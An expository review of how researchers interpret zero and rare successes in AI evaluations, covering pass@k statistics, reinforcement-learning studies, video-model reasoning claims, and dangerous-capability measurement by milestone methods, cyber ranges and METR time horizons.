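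A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, but they report a success rate of 0.57% for the untrained model on the same set. The way they selected the problems could explain this. A model with a 0.57% success rate on a problem has a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a search through thousands of problems will pick up many that the model can occasionally solve. The usual formula for zero successes doesn't account for this selection, because it assumes that the tester chose the problem before seeing the results.

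A limit on answer length can also make a model score zero on a problem. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, without changing the model, the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

Sampling noise can make learning look more sudden than it is. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a model on 1,024 maths problems and tested it with 64 attempts at each. In one continuation of the run, 120 problems went from no successes to at least one, but 116 went from at least one to none. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% would count as solved in 47% of such tests, so many of these switches may be due to chance.

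Zhu and colleagues found that a model's failed attempts on problems it later solved showed more uncertainty near the beginning than its other failed attempts, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. They used this difference to give failed attempts different advantages even when every attempt in a group had failed. Pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, which is only about three and two problems, since each exam has 30.

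Other problems remain unsolved after long periods of ordinary training. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, followed 147 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times each. They trained the model for 1,200 steps on 2,000 problems, including these 147. Average pass@8 on the 147 rose to about 24% within 400 steps and then levelled off, and more than 75% of them still had no successes at the end. With 128 problems per step, each problem came up about 77 times. A problem whose success rate stayed at 0.1% would have had a 46% chance of being solved even once during the run.

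### Does training create abilities or make them reliable?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at pass@128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

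Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256 if it concentrates success on fewer problems. Suppose a model has a 5% success rate on every problem, and training raises that rate to 80% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 would rise from 5% to 40%, but pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training mainly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more likely answers, although this comparison covered only two problems.

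Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. Random guessing would score 64% on AIME at pass@1,024, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 hard GSM8K problems and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

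By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, produced a 7-billion-parameter model that beat its base model at every k. The base model's size was therefore not what had limited it.

### From no successes to nearly 100%

Standard maths and coding problems may be a poor test of new abilities, because base models can already solve many of them with enough attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead created problems that no model should have seen before. They based the problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They also invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of problems, the program has to accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

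Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored zero on this family at pass@128. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded a program only if it passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. That share rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

Sun and colleagues used this training as a warm-up, then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They compared this jump to grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in small networks.

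The long flat period may have hidden steady progress. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce a success about every 13 steps. A rate that doubled every 65 steps would take about 430 steps to rise from 0.01% to 1%, and that rise would look flat on an ordinary graph.

These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning can only improve pass@1, but they don't prove that the original model's success rate was zero. If the team made 128 attempts at each of its 100 test problems, the failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to 0.023%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, so whether a model "already" has an ability depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. A model that goes from succeeding once in a million attempts to succeeding almost every time has, for practical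 purposes, gained a new ability.

The warm-up did not work on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose modestly but no program ever passed them all. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, up from almost none, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

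### Discovery followed by sharpening

Both effects can occur in the same training run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Its pass@1,024 on maths problems rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. They concluded that the model first discovers new ways of reasoning and then learns to use them reliably.

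The early rise is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because the model may have become better at finishing and presenting solutions it could already work out. The training also rewarded it for putting its answers in the required format, and the limit on answer length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens over the run. The later plateau could also mean few solvable problems remained in the test. Tang and colleagues themselves describe the discovered abilities as dormant and call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

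Model size still made a large difference. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a version with 104 billion parameters reached 72% after 5,200. A plateau in the smaller model would therefore be weak evidence of the larger model's limit.

### Why partial credit worked in one study and failed in another

Rewards for partial progress, called dense rewards, got Sun and colleagues' model to start learning, but they failed in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025). In that study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

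The model never solved the problem during training. If it could trace any branch correctly and simply chose one at random, it would have been right about 10% of the time, so it probably had a more basic difficulty than choosing the wrong branch. Prakash and Buvanesh tried ordinary reinforcement learning, two methods that reward individual steps, and one that encourages varied attempts. All four failed on this problem, but they worked on a graph with three short branches that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

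The two kinds of partial credit measure different things. Sun and colleagues' reward came from running the program. If one program passed three tests out of ten and another passed five, the second got a higher reward, although both had failed. The step rewards in the graph study instead depended on the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer:

value of a step = success rate after the step − success rate before it

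The researchers estimated both rates by having a model finish the solution several times. When every continuation failed, both rates and the value of the step were zero. These rewards were dense only if the model sometimes succeeded.

This doesn't fully explain the failure. Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models, which solved the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time, to finish the solutions. Between 50% and 60% of steps then had a non-zero value, but the model being trained still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the stronger models worked too differently from the one being trained. Partial credit has to distinguish better failures from worse ones and also reward changes that the model can build on. The PREPEND result fits this, because passing more tests there did not lead to a complete program.

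When a dense reward works, as in Manufactoria, it suggests that the model could already produce useful parts of a solution, but does not show that the model could combine them.

### Easier problems as a bridge

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded when they left the training method alone and added easier graphs. They mixed the types of graph in equal shares.

| Graphs added to the training set | Did the model learn the hard task? |
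|---|---|
| None | No |
| Five branches, five nodes each | Yes |
| Two branches, five nodes each | No |
| Five branches, two nodes each | No |
| All three easier types | Yes |

With only two branches, the model learned to check two and then answer, which fails when there are ten. With very short branches, it learned to look up the answer in the list without following a path. The middle type required the same search as the hard graphs but was easy enough that the model sometimes succeeded. Adding all three types worked too, so a developer may not need to know in advance which one will help.

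A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. This suggests that training on easier graphs built a general search method that also worked on harder ones. The original score of zero accurately reflected the model's lack of a working method for the hard graphs, but it was a poor predictor of how much training the model needed.

Sun and colleagues found that the choice of easier problems also mattered in Manufactoria. After some basic training, practice on matching patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, but practice on comparing numbers did not, even though the two sets of problems were about equally difficult.

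Qu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about easier problems. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's results on the hard maths problems after different kinds of training. "Partial solutions" means the model also practised on versions of the hard problems that included the start of a correct solution.

| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
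| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, with partial solutions, about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

They attribute the harm from easy problems to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of those that don't. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one. Some of the harm may also have come simply from the easy problems leaving fewer attempts for the hard ones.

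The graph model had no successes to learn from, so easier graphs could only help. The maths model already succeeded about once in 175 attempts, often enough to learn from the hard problems alone. The easier graphs also required the same method as the hard ones, while one maths problem may have little in common with another. Easier problems are therefore most likely to help when the model never solves the hard ones and the easier ones require the skill it lacks.

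### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, uses partial solutions in training much as the Stanford team used them in forecasting. For each hard problem, they found the shortest opening of a correct solution that let the model succeed at least once. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. Training never rewarded the model for writing the opening itself, but the model's success rate without help still rose.

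They explain this by an overlap between the positions the model reaches with and without help. With help, the model learns to finish from a promising position, so without help it only has to reach a similar one. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the given opening. It then solved more problems with help but did worse without it. Restating the opening in its own words apparently helped the model learn to reach a promising position unaided.

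The table's results come from the training problems, so memorised answers may account for some of the gains. Results on other problems are better evidence of a general improvement. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, POPE raised pass@1 from 49.6% to 53.1% on AIME 2025 and from 31.0% to 37.8% on HMMT, another maths competition. After training to copy full solutions, the model scored only 2.0% on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues think these solutions were too unlike the model's own reasoning.

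Zhu and Han measured how much help the model needed on their 147 problems, using solutions written by a stronger model:

| Share of the solution shown | pass@8 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| 100% | 85.4% |

Giving the model the first quarter of the solution raised its pass@8 from 2.2% to 34.0%. On many of these problems, the model could do much of the work but rarely found the right start. After training on 128 of the problems, with the help gradually withdrawn, it averaged 47.3% on nine tests, compared with 44.3% after ordinary training on all 2,000 problems.

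The difference was larger on 22 new problems that the original model had also failed 64 times each. Its success rate on these rose from 0.6% to 23.9% with ordinary training and to 31.8% when training included hints. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on other problems, without hints. With only 22 problems, the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

### How much prior exposure is enough?

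None of these remedies shows what a model must have learned in pretraining, because the training data of most public models is unknown. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial maths problems, controlling every example. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

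In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of this length but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard tests. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model sometimes solved, also raised pass@128 on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations that it had almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the dispute had tested problems of different difficulty. They recommend training on problems that a model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k.

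The second experiment varied models' exposure to a particular setting for word problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly but included only simple two-operation problems from the other. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them from the less familiar setting.

When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning could therefore build on a small number of simple examples, but 100,000 practice problems could not replace them.

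The 1% figure is unlikely to apply to other models. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million tokens if the percentages are shares of tokens. A large model's training data could contain that many tokens on a subject that makes up far less than 1% of the total. The amount that worked was ten times the amount that failed, so the threshold could be anywhere between them.

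## Veo 3: treating any success as evidence of an ability

Video models such as Google's Veo 3 generate a short video from a starting picture and a written instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used Veo 3 to solve visual problems that it had no specific training for. Given a picture of a maze, for instance, it had to generate a video of a red circle moving along the paths to a green one.

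The team wrote that a success rate above zero "suggests that the model possesses the ability to solve the task", an inference that researchers more often leave implicit. They took a rate close to 1 to show that the model solves the task reliably.

### The tests and the two further claims

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, generating 12 videos for each and judging the results themselves. It succeeded all 12 times at sharpening a blurred photo, but only once each at colouring a black-and-white photo and popping numbered bubbles in order. They also used larger samples to measure its performance on seven tasks, including mazes, symmetrical patterns and visual analogies. The study used 18,384 videos in total.

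Veo 3 scored 78% at pass@10 on 5×5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. A program checked each video for illegal moves, such as passing through a wall.

The team also concluded that measured performance is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better prompt might always raise it. They predicted from the gains between Veo 2 and Veo 3 that video models will become general-purpose vision models, much as large language models became general-purpose tools for text.

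### What a few successes can show

One success in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. The 12 videos for each task also appear to repeat a single example, so even 12 successes would be weak evidence that the model can handle other examples.

Some successes may come from a language model rather than the video model. Google's software uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before passing it to the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, on which the system succeeded in 67% of attempts. To rule this out for mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve these tasks from the picture alone. But a language model that solves a task only occasionally could still account for a video model's occasional success.

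Veo 3's pass@10 score of 78% on mazes could come from an average success rate on a single attempt of 14%, if all the mazes were equally difficult, or of 78%, if it always solved some mazes and never solved the others.

In another measured task, Veo 3 had to line up between one and nine animals from a photo, and a program counted them. Veo 3 reached 93% at pass@10, but ten random guesses at the number would reach 69%.

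Someone also has to find the successful video. Veo 3 tends to keep changing the scene after finishing a task, so for several tasks Wiedemer and colleagues reported the score of the best frame as well as the last. An eight-second video has 192 frames, so the best frame of ten attempts is the best of 1,920 images. The team acknowledges that a user would not know in advance which frame to choose. A program can check a path through a maze without knowing the solution, but the team scored object outlines by comparing them with ones people had drawn.

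### Scores below chance

In the analogy tests, the model saw how one object changed and had to change a second object in the same way. Another model then matched the result to one of three options, so random guessing would score 33%. Veo 3 did well on changes in colour or size, but both Veo models scored below 33% on reflections and rotations.

A score below chance suggests a systematic error. Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated the object, but around the wrong axis, while Veo 2 tended to copy it unchanged. When the team took the majority answer from several attempts, accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of attempts rose.

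Under the team's rule, any success rate above zero would still suggest the ability. Suppose a model chooses the right option 25% of the time and one wrong option 60% of the time. It would score 94% at pass@10, yet a majority vote would usually give the wrong answer. More attempts would not change which answer the model gives most often, although a better instruction or more training might.

### Is measured performance a lower bound?

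The team had good evidence that prompts matter. They tried ten wordings of the instruction to complete a symmetrical pattern. Depending on the wording, the success rate ranged from 8% to 48% for recognisable shapes and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. Each rate comes from 25 patterns, so 4% is a single success. A tester who had tried only the wording that scored 4% could easily have concluded that Veo 3 had almost no ability to complete random patterns.

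Changing the picture can help as well. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, asked video models to predict which of three buckets a ball would fall into. When an image editor turned the original simple line drawings into realistic photos of a billiard ball and wooden shelves, Veo 3.1's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 59.3%. Wan2.2, a public model that had scored close to chance on the drawings, beat Veo 3.1 on the photos. Pictures that looked three-dimensional but had unnatural textures mostly made no significant difference, so the improvement probably came from the realism.

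These results support the claim that one prompt can understate an ability. But the score may not be a "lower bound" on the video model's own ability, because lucky guesses, the language model that rewrites the prompt, and choosing the best frame with hindsight can all inflate the score.

The claim also prevents failure from counting against an ability. Wiedemer and colleagues applied it even to tasks that Veo 3 failed, such as showing how to fold laundry or move a sofa through a small door. If a success shows that the model has an ability and a failure shows only that the prompt was poor, no result could show that the model lacks the ability.

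A tester could avoid this by deciding in advance how hard to look for a better prompt. Geirhos and colleagues automated part of that search by generating 20 versions of the picture for each kind of task. If a model failed with all 20 and with several wordings of the instruction, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacked the ability, though not proof.

### Short tasks and long ones

A month after the Veo 3 paper, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They generated six videos for each case and rated them as good, moderate or bad. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, rotate an object by a small angle and fold a simple shape. It failed almost every time on long routes with many branches, and its shapes often broke apart when a task needed several folds. They concluded that video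 models were not yet reliable enough to reason on their own.

The same researchers turned their 59 cases into a benchmark called MME-CoF and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score six models from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Veo 3 scored 1.89 for the stability of the picture but only 0.54 for following the instruction, so a video could look convincing without solving the problem.

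The exact scores may be unreliable. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several AI judges twice on the same videos, and between 55% and 93% of the scores changed. Some judges also gave high marks to videos with obvious mistakes. Six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so MME-CoF cannot show that Veo 3 never solves the long tasks. Its results don't contradict the Veo 3 paper, which mostly tested whether the model ever succeeds.

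Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, found one reason long tasks are harder. They tested two public models on mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a lake. Success depended mainly on route length and hardly at all on the number of lakes, and it dropped sharply at about 12 steps. If the models had a fixed chance of a mistake at each step, success should have declined more gradually.

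The team then generated a video of part of the route, used its last frame to start the next video, and repeated this. Together with a method for choosing promising attempts, this raised success on long mazes from 7% to 67%. The models could therefore generate correct parts of the route through mazes that they nearly always failed to solve in a single video.

However, they needed a program to choose the attempts, and that program had to know where the elf, the gift and the lakes were. A single random attempt solved 40.7% of the 4-by-4 mazes and 1.8% of the 10-by-10 mazes. The pool of attempts included at least one correct video for 92.0% of the small mazes and 11.3% of the large ones. Choosing well could make the models fairly reliable on small mazes, but most large mazes had no correct video to choose.

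### Did newer models become reliable?

Repeating the original 5-by-5 maze test on newer models would be the most direct way to check the forecast. Geirhos and colleagues reused the mazes with Veo 3.1, but they plotted the reduction in errors from using better pictures, not a comparison with Veo 3. Other studies used different mazes and scoring rules. In *MMGR* (2025), Veo 3 scored between 39% and 52% on mazes, while Sora 2 scored at most 10%. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that Sora 2 solved some square mazes but failed all 50 attempts at hexagonal ones and all 50 at circular ones, so success on one shape of maze was a poor guide to success on another.

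In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested models on mazes and two harder puzzles. In FlowFree, the player connects matching colours without crossing the lines. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after a wrong move. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Mazes | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
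| Sora 2 | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 26.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same model, trained on solved puzzles | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| The same model, with reinforcement learning as well | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

After training on solved puzzles, Wan2.2 went from complete failure on mazes to scoring well above Veo 3.1, with no increase in model size. Veo 3.1's partial success therefore didn't show that it was closer to solving mazes reliably than a model that had scored zero. But the same training barely helped with the other two puzzles, so task data was not enough for every task.

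Broader tests also found that newer models were far from reliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored videos on both reaching the goal and obeying the rules. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The team kept a task only if at least one model solved a sample of it and at least one failed. This makes the benchmark good for comparing models, but it leaves out tasks that all of them could already do or that none could.

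By late 2026, the forecast of general-purpose vision models had not come true for these kinds of reasoning. The original argument for it was also weaker than it looked. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and outsiders cannot tell whether Veo 3 improved because of its size, its data or something else. Wiedemer and colleagues noted that pass@10 was consistently higher than pass@1, but this is true of any model that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

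### Task data and scale

Two large collections of visual puzzles show how much a model can improve by training on examples of the task. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) trained a larger version of Wan2.2 on up to 500,000 examples and tested it on familiar and new kinds of puzzle. The scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

| Training examples | Familiar kinds of puzzle | New kinds of puzzle |
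|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Humans, for comparison | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The model improved even on kinds of puzzle it had not been trained on, so it did more than memorise methods. But it stopped improving after about 200,000 examples, with scores still well below those of humans.

Xu and colleagues later expanded the collection to 300 tasks, many of them harder. With the team's training, the same version of Wan2.2 improved from 0.157 to 0.808 on familiar tasks and from 0.207 to 0.532 on new ones. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.547 on the new tasks without that training, so a model can reach that level without practicing on this collection.

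The effect of scale is easier to see when researchers train every model from scratch. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes this way, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was given a solved 2-by-2-by-2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine moves, and had to generate a video of the moves. Only three faces were visible, so the model had to keep track of colours that went out of sight. The models soon learned to draw a convincing cube, but took much longer to put the colours in the right places.

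After about 9 × 10^18 FLOPs of training, the largest model showed all the visible colours correctly after only 0.3% of moves, while a model with 70 million parameters did so after 44.6%. With about 30 times as much computation, the largest model reached 83.7%, so a tester who compared the two models early on would have wrongly picked the smaller one. The loss would also have been a misleading guide to accuracy. After 1.5 million training videos, the largest model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model but was right after only 3.7% of moves, compared with 41% for the smaller model.

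Adding data without enlarging the model helped much less. Going from 5 million to 8 million videos raised a 120-million-parameter model's accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.3%. Teaching a model to track the colours as symbols helped far more, raising the smallest model's accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same number of videos. A separate model with only 2.8 million parameters, which worked with the colours directly and generated no video, got every step right in more than 92% of 20-move sequences. The rules of the cube were therefore easy to learn, and the video models' main difficulty was keeping track of the hidden colours while generating pictures.

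## Safety evaluations: partial completion as an early warning

Researchers can wait to see whether a video model learns to solve mazes, but evaluators of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into company networks, need a warning before a model succeeds so that developers have time to build safeguards. That time may be short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed that the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks two years before Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

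Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that even a low success rate may be unacceptable on a dangerous task. Evaluators therefore measure how much of the task a model completes, and try to warn of the danger before it succeeds.

### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer account by Højmark's team, describes the procedure. Evaluators first let the model attempt the whole task several times. If it never succeeds, they split the task into steps, called milestones, and start the model repeatedly from the point where all the earlier steps are complete. They then multiply the success rates:

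P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)

If a task has four steps and the model completes each 30% of the time, its success rate on the whole task is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, which is about one success in 123 attempts. An evaluator who made 123 attempts would still have a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

The milestone method also gives a more precise estimate. With N full attempts, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true success rate p, is

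(1/p − 1) / N

With N attempts at each step, it is approximately

[(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N

In the example, the first formula gives 122/N and the second 9.3/N, so using milestones cuts the variance by a factor of 13. With N = 100, the typical error falls from about 0.9 to 0.25 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues proved that splitting a task this way never increases the variance, provided the model can solve the task only by completing those steps in that order.

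If the model never completes one of the steps, the product of its success rates on the steps is zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues brought in a human expert. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns to them, and the expert picks the first one that looks useful. If the expert picks the i-th action, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

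The expert method greatly underestimates success on easy tasks, because it halves the estimate even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a model had to keep doubling a number. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is what eight first choices would produce.

### Why milestone estimates run low

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten harmless tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes solve. They ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each step. They scored the full attempts twice, first requiring the right answer at every step in order, then requiring only the right final answer. The table shows four of the tasks.

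| Task | Milestone estimate | Every step right, in order | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Follow clues through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval contained the observed success rate on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on all ten, and the observed rate fell outside the interval on seven.

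The estimates were low because models found solutions that the chosen steps did not cover. Models could do some steps in a different order and could sometimes skip one. In one task, a model that had failed the earlier steps could still guess the next answer from 12 options. In another, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Models also sometimes completed a step without submitting the result.

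The estimate also depends on the work the second step starts from. On the program-modifying task, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first step, and the resulting programs were poor. Continuing from those programs produced the estimate of 0.1%. When the team started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, higher than either observed rate. A milestone estimate can therefore also be too high if the evaluator starts the model from better work than it would have produced itself.

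In a safety test, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Højmark's team advised against using the milestone method or the expert method for critical decisions. They made an exception for a narrow range of tasks whose steps must be done in order, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which requires downloading the software, creating the wallet and then generating an address.

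### What a record of zeros can rule out

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how much reassurance it gives when a model fails every attempt at every step of a task. Their example has four steps, and the model fails ten times at each.

If the success rate at each step were 8.8%, 40 failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing all four steps in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or 0.006%. Unequal rates that make 40 failures equally likely give a smaller product. Reaching the same bound with full attempts alone would take about 61,000 failures. The 40 failures support this bound only if no other route exists, which was not the case in most of Højmark and colleagues' tests.

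What happens after a failure also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many tries at individual steps a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. Given a record of 40 zeros, the limit is 169 tries if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

The model that completes each step 30% of the time needs about 13 step attempts on average to finish all four steps if it keeps its progress. If each failure sends it back to the start, it needs about 175. An evaluator who reports only the 0.8% success rate on full attempts could therefore badly underestimate a model that can save its work and try again.

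Even the weaker guarantee assumes that the model does no better in real use than it did from the evaluator's prepared starting points, an assumption the test results cannot confirm.

### From steps to full completions on the cyber ranges

AISI measures partial progress on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", it records the average number of steps a model completes as it uses more tokens. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

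Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate between 26% and 88%, and three with a rate between 7% and 65%.

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to complete each one 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. A gain of about two percentage points at each step would double the completion rate.

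The results also depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt and found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that limit, especially for recent models. However, both ranges represent small networks without active defences, and the model starts with access already gained, so completing them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

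### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures partial success across many tasks instead of along one. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

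odds of success = (h/t)^β

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The estimate depends most on the tasks between those a model nearly always solves and those it nearly always fails. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning an estimated 50% success rate on tasks that take people that long. Its results varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task only six times,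 so GPT-5 might occasionally solve some of the tasks it failed every time.

Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. By March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published a new update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

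### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and evaluators are running out of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

AISI had the same problem with its own time horizons for cyber tasks, which use an 80% success rate. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the horizon, just as a score of zero gives only an upper bound.

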